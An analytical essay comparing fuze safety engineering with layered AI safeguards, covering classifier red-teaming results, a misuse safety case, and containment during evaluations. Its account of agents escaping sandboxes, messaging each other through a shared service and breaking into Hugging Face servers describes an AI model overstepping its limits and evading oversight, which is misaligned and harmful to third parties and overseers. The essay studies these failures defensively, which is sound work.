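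Fuze practice also suggests that no employee, account or setting should be able to switch off more than one gate, just as neither half of an arming circuit can arm a fuze by itself. The model should have no access to the systems that run the gates. If the company cannot isolate a shared component, such as the service that stores customers' permissions, it should hold that component to the same standard as the gates.

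The largest improvement would probably come from a gate that does not use the conversation as input. A code published by the network's owner shows that someone in control of the network has agreed to a test, however the customer words the request. Attestation of the customer's machine would be another kind of evidence. Neither check depends on a classifier's training data, but the same company would operate both and could configure them wrongly.

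The company could borrow the idea of subverted safety testing to find out how well it had separated the gates. In an isolated test system, it would switch off all the gates but one, run a large set of dangerous requests, and repeat this for each gate. Comparing the results would show which requests got past several gates, and whether this happened more often than it would if the gates failed independently. Even a good result would hold only for requests like those in the test, and people looking for a weakness the gates share would try other kinds too.

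## Failure rates and how they are shown

The fourth premise of the AI argument is that someone can put an upper bound on how often all the gates fail together. MIL-STD-1316 sets such bounds for fuzes, but the strictest are so low that nobody can confirm them by testing finished fuzes. Engineers test the parts and use the results to calculate the fuze's failure rate, and the calculation depends on the parts failing independently.

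### Limits for each phase

*MIL-STD-1316E* requires designers to calculate a failure rate for every phase from manufacture until the munition reaches safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer need protection. It sets separate limits for arming too early and for functioning (setting off the munition) too early.

| Phase | Unintended arming | Unintended functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
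| Before a tube-launched munition leaves the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From tube exit, or from the start of arming if there is no tube, to safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center talk, which cites Revision F, gives the same figures.

The standard does not explain why the arming limit is looser in the later phases, but those phases are much shorter. A fuze may spend twenty years in magazines and on trucks with people around it, but only a fraction of a second in the barrel. An armed shell also won't explode until something fires its detonator. If fuzes armed in the barrel as often as the standard allows, at most one in a hundred of them could then explode without exceeding the limit for functioning.

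The limits apply to the whole safety system. Fowler points out that if a weapon has several firing units, they must share the limit, so with two units, each may fail at most once in two million.

### Why two features at one in a thousand

Suppose engineers test *n* fuzes and none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *n* is about 3/*p*, this chance falls to 5 percent, and engineers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *p*. They therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below one in a thousand, and about 3 million to show a rate below one in a million.

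In 1999, Fowler put the price of a safety and arming device at between $500 and $15,000. Even at the lowest price, 3 million devices would cost $1.5 billion. If each of the Navy's 175,000 Mark Series devices counts as one trial, their record of no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 58,000, with 95 percent confidence.

Two independent safety features make the problem manageable. If each fails once in a thousand times, both fail once in a million. Engineers can test each feature separately, with about 6,000 trials in all. Fowler adds that one in a thousand is closer to the reliability already expected of these devices, which may have to work up to 99.5 percent of the time.

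Tests of finished devices provide little of the evidence about failure rates. In the production system Fowler describes, a manufacturer makes devices in lots of 151 to 500 and checks every device. An independent laboratory then tests 15 devices from each lot, exposing some of them to extreme conditions. Fowler concedes that 15 are too few to describe the lot statistically. If all 15 pass, the result rules out only failure rates above about 18 percent.

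The Navy relies instead on the principle that a device will work if engineers designed it correctly and the factory built it as designed. Inspectors check during production that the factory followed the design, but they can miss mistakes. In one case, a technician wrongly hardened a latch and did not report it. The latch developed tiny cracks and later broke in drop and safety tests, although the device had passed all the standard fuze tests. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires designers to verify the failure rate only "to the extent practical by test and analysis".

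### What shared failures do to the calculation

The beta-factor model, a simple tool from reliability engineering, shows why Fowler forbids multiplying the failure rates of features that depend on each other. It assumes that each feature fails with probability *p* and that a fraction *b* of those failures comes from a cause that disables both features. The chance that both fail is then

P = *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

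The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. P is therefore about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent.

| Fraction of each feature's failures that disable both | Chance that both fail, per million |
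|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 101 |
| All | 1,000 |

When shared failures account for most of the combined failure rate, making each feature more reliable helps much less. If engineers made both features ten times more reliable but a tenth of each feature's failures were still shared, the combined rate would fall tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Adding a third feature with the same shared weakness would lower the rate by less than 1 percent.

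The fraction *b* is also hard to measure. Engineers cannot estimate it by testing the two features separately. In a joint test with *p* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.1, they would need about 10,000 trials to see ten failures of one feature, and only about one of the ten would be shared. Fuze designers therefore argue for independence mainly from physics.

### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram of how smaller faults could combine to cause an unwanted event, such as a fuze arming in storage. Engineers assign a probability to each basic fault, then work up the tree to calculate the probability of the event. The points where faults combine are called gates, but these are logic symbols, unrelated to the gates that withhold an AI capability.

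At an AND gate, all the faults below must occur. If two independent faults have probabilities A and B, the result is A × B. At an OR gate, either fault is enough, and the result is A + B − AB. Subtracting AB avoids double-counting the case in which both faults occur. As the Army talk shows, simply adding the probabilities would give three people who each flip a coin a 150 percent chance of getting at least one head, when the correct figure is 87.5 percent. For very small probabilities, the subtraction hardly matters.

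If a fuze has two independent locks that each fail once in a thousand times, and it arms when both fail, an AND gate joins the two failures and gives a probability of one in a million, which is exactly the limit. If both locks are attached to a housing that breaks once in 100,000 times, and this break also lets the fuze arm, an OR gate adds the fault. The total rises to about 11 in a million, or about 11 times the limit.

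The fault tree includes the housing only if an engineer thought to put it there. According to the Army talk, a fault tree is mainly meant to show that the design has no single-point failures. The speaker is suspicious of very low results and says that a calculation that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion misses the point of the analysis. The probabilities of individual faults come from handbooks, historical documents and cautious engineering judgement. Nobody would think of some faults, such as one from the speaker's career in which certified components failed because someone had marked them "pass".

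### Software in a fault tree

Electronic parts wear out, and engineers can look up failure rates for many of them. A program instead fails when an input exposes a mistake in it, and nobody knows how often that will happen. The Army's review board avoids the problem by using the software failure rate of around 100 percent mentioned earlier.

This lets engineers "prune" the tree by removing everything below the software fault, since no detail there could make the result worse. If an AND gate joins the software to a mechanical safeguard that fails once in a million times, the combined probability is 1 × 0.000001, and the fuze still meets the limit. If the mechanical safeguard instead fails once in a thousand times, the combined rate is also one in a thousand, which is far too high. Pruning therefore works only when the other branch meets the limit by itself.

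The 100 percent figure is Army practice, not a rule of *MIL-STD-1316E*, which lets each service add its own criteria. The standard requires designers to work out how much the software contributes to releasing a safety feature. If the software controls a feature directly, they must also analyse and test the software in detail. Janow advises designers to limit safety-critical software and make only one logic device safety-critical if a fuze has several.

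Most AI gates would get no credit under the Army's rule. Of the four gates described earlier, the model's trained refusal and both classifiers are software, so the staff who review accounts would have to meet the limit alone. The rule is harsh, because a classifier that stops most dangerous requests is clearly better than nothing. But companies would have to show how much better, and their best evidence comes from people paid to attack the gates.

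### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to protect against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject. They considered these the most dangerous kind of jailbreak because a novice building such a weapon would need detailed, correct help with many steps.

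The team first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote example requests and replies for each category. The team added translated and reworded versions, along with known types of jailbreak, and used all of this to fine-tune two classifiers. One screens the user's request, and the other scores the reply token by token as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

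For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team the system, or attack it to find its weaknesses. About 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten dangerous questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six.

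This prototype also refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers to guard against chemical weapons, using a much longer list of harmless content. In automated tests, the new system blocked more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, while the model blocked 14 percent with its training alone. The new system increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

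People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused nearly half of all traffic, while the practical version faced only automated attacks. The red-team result is therefore not evidence of how well the practical version would resist determined people.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a random sample of the red team's prompts. Attacks succeeded 14 percent of the time against the model's trained refusal, 2 percent with the input classifier added, and 0.5 percent with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other two layers. If it stopped a much larger fraction when working alone, that would suggest the layers share weaknesses.

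One report seemed to answer all ten questions, but the cause was a fault in the software around the classifiers, which let users receive up to 128 tokens of a reply after the output classifier had flagged it. The gate failed even though the classifier worked, much as two sound locks fail when their housing breaks. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions that one universal jailbreak was found in a bug bounty on this generation of classifiers, probably in a later contest than the one in the paper.

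The paper also multiplies probabilities to estimate an attacker's chances. It assumes that an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of making a weapon, based on the most successful participant's results. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps would then be 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and acknowledge that it treats the steps as independent. A universal jailbreak would violate that assumption because it would give access to nearly all the steps together.

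### The 2026 version

In the first design, a classifier checked each reply without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that some harmful replies looked harmless without the request, so they trained one classifier to check the whole exchange. It needed 50 percent more computation than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce that, they added a first screening by a classifier that needs less computation and passes on only suspicious exchanges.

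The first stage of the final system is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model already produces as it writes. It adds almost no computation. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

Anthropic paid red teams to try to get four systems to answer eight dangerous questions. It counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

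| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computation, with the older design as 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073 percent |
| One classifier that reads the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038 percent |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036 percent |
| Probe and classifier (final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050 percent |

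The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage.

The new design clearly saves a lot of computation, but it reduces wrongful refusals by less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the earlier paper. When they rebuilt the older design themselves, its rate was only 0.073 percent.

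There is some evidence that the final system is harder to break, but it is weak. With one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as one in 42,000 at 95 percent confidence, which is higher than the rate measured for the older design. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the final one would do this well by chance about 15 percent of the time. Anthropic also changed half of the questions and raised the rewards between campaigns, so the two systems were not tested under the same conditions.

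A clean result from a bounty programme does not set an upper bound on the failure rate either. In the bounty on the two-stage system, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The designs also have different fault trees. In the older one, a harmful exchange had to get past both classifiers, so an AND gate joined their failures. In the final system, the second classifier never checks an exchange that the probe lets through. If the probe misses a harmful exchange, only the model's own refusal remains, so the probe is a single point of failure within the classifier system.

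Anthropic reduced this risk by making the probe so cautious that it sends about 110 exchanges to the second stage for every one the system refuses. When both stages examine an exchange, they complement each other fairly well. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores matched the separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other, even though all were trained on the same kind of data.

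### Failures per fuze and failures per request

The limit on failures before arming begins is one in a million per fuze over its whole time in storage and handling, which Fowler expects to last at least 20 years. An arsenal of a million fuzes that just met the limit would have about one such failure over that period.

A limit of one failure in a million requests is far weaker than a limit of one in a million per customer. A service that handled a billion requests would have 1,000 failures, and a customer who sent 10,000 requests would have about a 1 percent chance of at least one. To reach one in a million for that customer, the gates could fail only once in ten billion requests. This arithmetic assumes that failures occur at random, which they do not when people make repeated deliberate attempts.

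In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported a red-team figure in yet another unit, about 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. A vulnerability is a method that whoever finds it can reuse, perhaps successfully every time. The figure therefore measures how hard the method was to find, not what share of dangerous requests gets through.

Anthropic's other main figure for 2026, the 0.05 percent refusal rate, measures how often the gates refuse requests, not how well they protect against dangerous ones. At a billion requests, it would mean 500,000 refusals, probably including many harmless requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also attacked versions of the classifiers, but the published counts come from Anthropic's own bounty programme. None of these figures is an upper bound on how often the gates fail together.

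### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

A developer could instead try to limit the harm that a model causes in a year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical company might do this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper, whose writers included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, considers novices with less than $30,000 who want to use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm.

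The company has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get them answered, and the company records how long each person takes. It tests account bans separately and adds the time an attacker would lose to them. The resulting curve shows how many hours an attacker would need to get past the safeguards for any number of requests.

Experts then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do. The expected harm is

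harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Safeguards reduce the chance of success by causing delay. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model could get all the help he needed in 10 days, and the red team's results suggest that getting past the safeguards would add 40 days. His chance of success on day 50 would then be what it would otherwise have been on day 10, and many people would have given up by then. The company subtracts the harm expected without the assistant from the harm expected with it, and releases the model only if the difference is below a threshold it has set.

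This calculation gives an upper bound on total harm, provided that the estimates are cautious enough, and it does not require anyone to know how often each gate fails. But much of it depends on expert judgement about rare events, and Clymer and colleagues call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It also treats each attempt as independent, although a single published jailbreak could help many people at once.

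Clymer and colleagues deal with that danger by simulating the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. Much like the Army's treatment of software, the simulation assumes that the safeguards fail and tests whether anything else keeps the risk acceptable. Here the remaining protection is the company's response. The red team keeps searching after release, and the company commits to strengthening its safeguards or restricting access within a month of finding that the risk is heading above the threshold. In the example simulation, the yearly risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is quick enough.

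The example has a margin only because the harm takes a long time to carry out. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and leave that case unsolved. An attack on a computer network could easily be that fast.

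## Safe separation before arming

The fifth premise of the AI argument is that, after some point, using the capability is safe for the people the gates protect. For a munition, that point is the safe separation distance, and the arming delay has to last until the munition has passed it.

Safe separation distance describes the explosion, while arming distance describes the fuze. People confuse them because engineers can express both in metres. Lalbahadur explains the difference using cars travelling at 50 miles per hour. If the safety authorities set a safe gap of five car lengths, a fuze that arms at 5.1 car lengths is acceptable, but one that arms at three is not.

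### How engineers set the distance

Fowler describes the danger zone as an envelope around the launcher in which an accidental detonation would endanger the crew. Its size depends on the warhead's blast and fragments, on how the launcher and the munition move, and on how much risk the services accept.

The US Navy paid a contractor to compare how the services made this calculation for weapons launched from aircraft. *Safe-Separation Analysis* (Hall, Holcombe and colleagues, 2006; updated 2007) found that the services' offices followed broadly similar steps. Engineers first use test detonations to learn what the warhead throws out. They sort the fragments by direction into zones, usually 5 or 10 degrees wide, and give each zone a number of fragments and a speed. They simulate the weapon's path, with variants for a hot and a cold rocket motor where data exist, and separately simulate the aircraft's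 path. They then simulate a detonation at about the time the fuze arms and calculate the probability that a fragment hits the aircraft, which most offices represent as a six-sided box.

The aircraft's own motion strongly affects its separation from the weapon. Analysts usually treat straight and level flight as the worst case, because the aircraft then follows its own weapon. Suppose an aircraft flies at 250 metres per second behind a missile that averages 500. After two seconds the missile has travelled 1,000 metres, but the gap is only 500 metres, and the aircraft is still flying towards any fragments. The gap grows faster if the pilot turns away. In one or two cases, the Navy's analysts at China Lake met the safety limit only by requiring such a turn.

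The accepted risk comes from an agreement that the Army, Navy and Air Force signed in 1978. It sets a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that a fragment hits the launching aircraft with enough energy to penetrate its skin. If the resulting distance would restrict tactics too much, the agreement allows a series of easier tests:

1. Engineers may multiply the probability of a hit by the probability that the warhead detonates as it arms. They may not set the second figure below one in 100, so a weapon can pass even if a detonation would hit the aircraft once in 100 times.
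2. They may count only hits on critical parts of the aircraft. China Lake interprets this as the probability of losing the aircraft, and may again multiply it by the probability of detonation.
3. If the weapon still fails, they may argue from a wider analysis that other dangers justify the shorter distance.

Nobody seems to know exactly why the limit is one in 10,000. It reportedly came from a 1973 letter about losses in Vietnam, but Hall and colleagues could not find the letter. They compared the limit with accident rates for F-16 fighters and Predator drones, about one in 10,000 flight hours, and with the rate at which enemy fire hit American aircraft in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, roughly one in 100 to one in 1,000 flights. They concluded that the limit was reasonable, but conceded that these rates measure different things. An hourly accident rate is a poor guide to how often a pilot's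 own weapon should be allowed to hit him, so the limit is best understood as a judgement the services have agreed on.

### Differences between the services

The services applied the agreement differently. The table combines the 2007 report with *Safe-Separation Analysis* (Hall, Terry and colleagues, 2008), a later briefing on the same study.

| Office | What it calculated | Limit it applied |
|---|---|---|
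| Navy, China Lake (powered weapons) | Probability of a hit, then of losing the aircraft | 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100 after allowing for the chance of detonation, or a comparison with other dangers |
| Navy, Patuxent River (bombs and other unpowered weapons) | Probability of a hit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Air Force, Eglin | Probability of a hit | The same as China Lake |
| Army, Redstone Arsenal (helicopters) | Probability of a hit by a fragment above a minimum energy or speed, and of losing the aircraft | 1 in 10,000 in the report; zero or 1 in a million in the briefing, with 1 in 10,000 in some cases |

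The entries for Patuxent River and the Air Force are less certain than the others because the contractor could not interview staff there and relied on briefings and experts elsewhere.

These choices affected how pilots could use some weapons shared by several services, because one office's analysis restricted or ruled out a use that another's permitted. Hall and colleagues also found no documented formal validation of any of the main computer programs for these analyses. The term "safe separation" can also mean that a weapon leaves the aircraft without striking it, so a programme office might think it had met one requirement when it had met the other.

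The premise about AI can hold despite some disagreement of this kind, since it requires only a point at which the risk is acceptable, and people may reasonably accept different risks. But the fuze engineers were at least all calculating the danger from the same kind of event, which they could test by detonating a warhead and counting the fragments.

### Whom the distance protects

The 1978 agreement identifies the launching system as the aircraft and its pilot. The Air Force's program can also check whether fragments would hit another aircraft in the same formation. None of the calculations covers people near the target.

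The safe-distance requirement depends heavily on who is at risk, as unmanned aircraft show. If a drone's own missile damages it, the operator is unharmed. By 2008, the services were arming more and more drones but had set no safe-distance requirement for them. The 2008 briefing recommended that engineers assess the risk to the drone but not have to meet a particular limit. Misuse of an AI model mostly harms outsiders, so a rule that protected only the company releasing the model would require equally little of that company.

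The services also shorten the distance when waiting is dangerous. A long arming delay gives a missile a long minimum range, and an enemy aircraft inside that range can fire while the pilot has no usable weapon. Fowler accepts compromises for targets that could retaliate, and under the 1978 agreement, analysts may count the reduced danger from enemy weapons as a benefit of arming early. In return, the tactical manuals must list the settings that expose crews to fragments from their own weapons. The delay is a drawback for bombs too, since one released too low may hit the ground before it arms.

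AI companies can similarly argue for releasing a capability early because attackers may soon have one like it, and defenders would otherwise have to face them without it. This argument is sometimes sound, but the pilot who accepts a shorter distance bears the risk himself and the manual warns him about it, while the people endangered by an early AI release usually haven't agreed to the risk.

### USS Tang

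On 24 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang was attacking a Japanese convoy in the Formosa Strait on her fifth patrol. She had hit a transport and had two torpedoes left, which her crew checked for about an hour before returning to finish the ship. The first ran straight, but the second curved sharply to the left and began to circle. Commander Richard O'Kane called for emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but according to the Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)*, the maneuver only moved the hit from the middle of the boat to the stern. Tang sank, and nine of her crew survived.

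The torpedo had an arming delay. The Navy's damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, explains that a small impeller armed the exploder by turning as the torpedo moved through the water. At the torpedo's normal speed of about 29 knots, arming took about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. The torpedo struck about 20 seconds after firing.

The exploder therefore measured how far the torpedo had run, which equals its distance from the submarine only if the torpedo runs straight and the submarine does not follow. In 20 seconds at 29 knots, a torpedo covers about 330 yards. If it ran in a rough circle back to its starting point, it was never much more than 100 yards from that point. The exploder armed after the required run, although the torpedo had never been 200 yards away.

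This could happen even when the exploder worked correctly, because the fault was in the torpedo's course, which the exploder could not sense. A second arming condition that also measured the run, or the time since firing, would not have helped, because a circling torpedo meets those conditions as easily as a straight one.

The report notes evidence that USS Tullibee had sunk in the same way seven months earlier, and mentions that the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was developing a device to prevent circular runs. Such a device addresses the false assumption, while a longer run before arming would have protected Tang only if the torpedo had still been unarmed when it circled back.

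Tang was lost more than twenty years before the Navy issued MIL-STD-1316, so the loss is not evidence that the standard's rules fail. But the same weakness can occur in other weapons. A fuze can use launch acceleration to confirm that a missile has travelled a certain distance, but that distance protects the crew only while the missile is flying away from them. A designer has to ask what else must be true for the measured quantity to mean separation, and whether anything checks those conditions.

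### Containment while the safeguards are off

AI developers sometimes switch off a model's refusals and classifiers to measure its full ability. The capability is then armed, so protection has to come from containment, which means isolating the system under test from networks and systems it could harm.

OpenAI was running such tests in July 2026 using ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents, which are copies of a model that work over many steps with software tools, and ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

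The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

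| Condition that OpenAI relied on | What OpenAI had done to secure it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | Tested and validated the sandbox | Agents reached it in May, and again from 8 July |
| Agents cannot contact one another | Left the communication tools off in most runs | They communicated through a service that the sandboxes shared |
| Staff will notice a breakout and stop it | Ran network security monitoring, but did not monitor the agents' written reasoning in these tests | An alert came on 27 June, and the test continued |
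| Repairs have restored the isolation | Removed known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July | Agents found a new way out within about a day |

The shared service, which let agents install software packages, had its own limited internet access and contained flaws unknown to OpenAI. The sandbox therefore isolated an agent only if the service was secure, much as Tang's exploder measured separation only if the torpedo ran straight. OpenAI evidently did not discover this dependence when it validated the sandbox.

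One warning came in late May, when, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The service failed on 4 July under the load of the agents' activity. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' access and made repairs, but the leaders handling the incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI detected the later activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) judged that the company had missed several of these signs and failed to act on them.

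Having so many protections missing at once would conflict with a fuze standard. The agents ran without the instructions, automatic reviews and classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products, and their reasoning was not monitored. Isolation was the only preventive barrier left, so it was close to a single point of failure. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that restoring the product's software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks.

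Testers cannot restore everything, because the test would then no longer measure the model's full ability, but they can keep monitors that only alert staff. These don't stop the model from trying, so they should hardly change the result before someone intervenes. OpenAI believes that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since the company had improved its monitors with what it learned from the investigation. Nobody outside the company has confirmed it. In a summary with the same title as the joint investigation, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the investigation's agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and of OpenAI's planned remedies.

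OpenAI has since changed several of the conditions. It is building more strongly isolated sandboxes and network controls that should hold even if one service fails. It now monitors reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and it continuously tests the isolation with simulated attacks. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. One lesson in the technical report is that security controls must be "independent of one another", which is nearly the same as MIL-STD-1316's requirement for a fuze's safety features.

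Anthropic disclosed a simpler failure on 30 July 2026, in which its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Hardening the sandbox would not prevent a repeat, because a model does not have to defeat a barrier that someone has left open. The better safeguard is to measure the isolation before each run and refuse to start if the measurement fails. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August on runs with internet access enabled. Isolation from the internet cannot be an arming condition for such runs, so the testers need some other limit on what the model can affect.

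### Why containment is harder than distance

Fuze engineers measure the warhead before they set the arming delay. An AI evaluation is meant to find out how dangerous the model is, so testers have to choose the containment before they know what it must withstand. OpenAI explains that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. That understanding came from earlier models, but a new model drove most of the attack.

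A developer could reduce this problem by testing in stages. It would start with easier tasks, most safeguards on and no shared services, and remove a safeguard only after the results showed that the containment had a wide margin. This would be slow, and a model might still behave differently on the hardest tasks. In the July tests, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so easier tasks might never have produced the behaviour that mattered.

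Containment also has to last for the whole test run. A fuze doesn't have to measure the distance again after a missile passes the safe distance, because the missile normally keeps going. A model under test stays within reach of the same network connections throughout, so gates on a test should be able to close again. If the isolation fails, the run should stop automatically, without waiting for staff to agree on what the alert means.

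### A head start for defenders

Companies can also try to create separation in time. In 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. The idea is that the capability's most dangerous uses should no longer work by the time it is widely available.

For any one flaw, the condition is simple. Let *a* be the time defenders take to find it, *b* the time to write a repair, *c* the time until a given user installs the repair, and *L* the lead over attackers. The user is protected in time only if

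*a* + *b* + *c* < *L*

Suppose defenders have a six-month lead, and they find a flaw in one month and repair it in another. A bank that installs the repair within three months is safe with a month to spare, but a hospital that takes six months is exposed for two. The access programme has only partial control over how long it takes to find and repair the flaw, and none over how long each organisation takes to install the repair.

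The lead is also uncertain. OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July, and theft of the model could end the lead suddenly. A restricted release, like the timer on a hand-placed charge, measures only how long people have had to get clear, and some may not have done so.

This makes it hard to judge what the restricted release of Mythos Preview achieved. Finding many new flaws would show that defenders had used the time, but the number of flaws measures only the first term. Better evidence would be the share of important systems that had installed the patches before attackers had a comparable model. Even then, nobody can observe how many attacks would have followed if Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once.

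OpenAI's incident includes a small example of the difficulty. On 6 July, the company told the developer of the shared service about the flaw its agents had exploited. Two days later, agents used a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet. How much safer a repair makes people overall depends on how many other flaws remain and how quickly a model can find them. A more capable model may well find some that the defenders' model missed.

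A head start can still be worthwhile, because once defenders have repaired a flaw everywhere, no later model can exploit it. Such a repair is the closest equivalent in network security to a safe distance. The benefit is largest for software that updates automatically, where *c* may be a few days, and smallest for old equipment in factories and hospitals, whose owners may never install the repair.

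### Capabilities that people can copy or reuse

A shell explodes once, in one place, and its fragments slow down as they fly, so the danger to the crew falls with distance and a safe distance can be calculated. A model's parameters, however, are a file. Anyone who copies it has the whole capability, and isolating the original machine does not affect the copy. Methods that a model discovers can also spread without becoming less effective. Greenblatt reports that after one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

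Some uses of a capability reach a safe point. If a company runs a model on an isolated copy of a customer's network and releases only the repairs, the danger from that job is largely over once everyone affected has installed the repairs. A developer that holds the only copy of a model can also lock it away. OpenAI did this after the July incident with the parameters of the model mainly responsible.

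A company that holds the only copy of a model can keep it separated from the systems it might harm, but only while the company's controls work. If the parameters leak or the company publishes them, it can no longer restore that separation. An arming delay before publication gives people time to prepare, and its length should depend on how long the repairs will take. The model will be just as dangerous to anyone who is still unprepared when the delay ends.

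## Failing safe and the cost of not working

The sixth premise of the AI argument is that people can tolerate losing a capability when a gate breaks and withholds it. Fuze designers deliberately accept a similar loss, a fuze that doesn't work. Fowler calls a design fail-safe if it prevents the fuze from functioning when components fail. He assumes that things will go wrong, so designers should finish their fault trees and similar analyses early, while they can still change the design so that a broken part leaves the fuze unarmed.

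Dynamic switches fail safe because the firing circuit stays uncharged if they stick. An AI company can build a gate on the same principle by releasing a reply only after the classifier has approved it. If the classifier crashes, the user gets no reply. If the company instead released every reply that the classifier had not objected to, a crash would let every reply through unchecked.

### Safety against reliability

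A safety and arming device may have to achieve both a safety failure rate of at most one in a million and a reliability of up to 99.5 percent. In a million fuzes that only just met both targets, one could arm in storage and 5,000 could fail in use. The targets conflict because any lock that has to open at launch may stick. Suppose each lock releases by accident once in a thousand times and opens correctly in 99.8 percent of launches, independently of the others.

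| Locks | Chance that all release by accident | Chance that all open at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.8 percent |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.6 percent |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 99.4 percent |

With three locks, an accidental release is extremely unlikely, but the fuze misses the reliability target.

The mistakes of AI gates add up in the same way. Four gates that each wrongly block 1 percent of honest requests would together block about 3.9 percent if their mistakes were independent, but only 1 percent if they all made the same mistakes. The independence that the third premise requires therefore causes more honest requests to be blocked.

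Designers can sometimes improve safety and reliability together. Using launch acceleration as a condition for arming a fuze improves both, because it rarely occurs by accident and almost always occurs in use. Better evidence could do the same for an AI gate. A stricter setting on the same evidence reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals.

### Duds and fuzes that rightly stay safe

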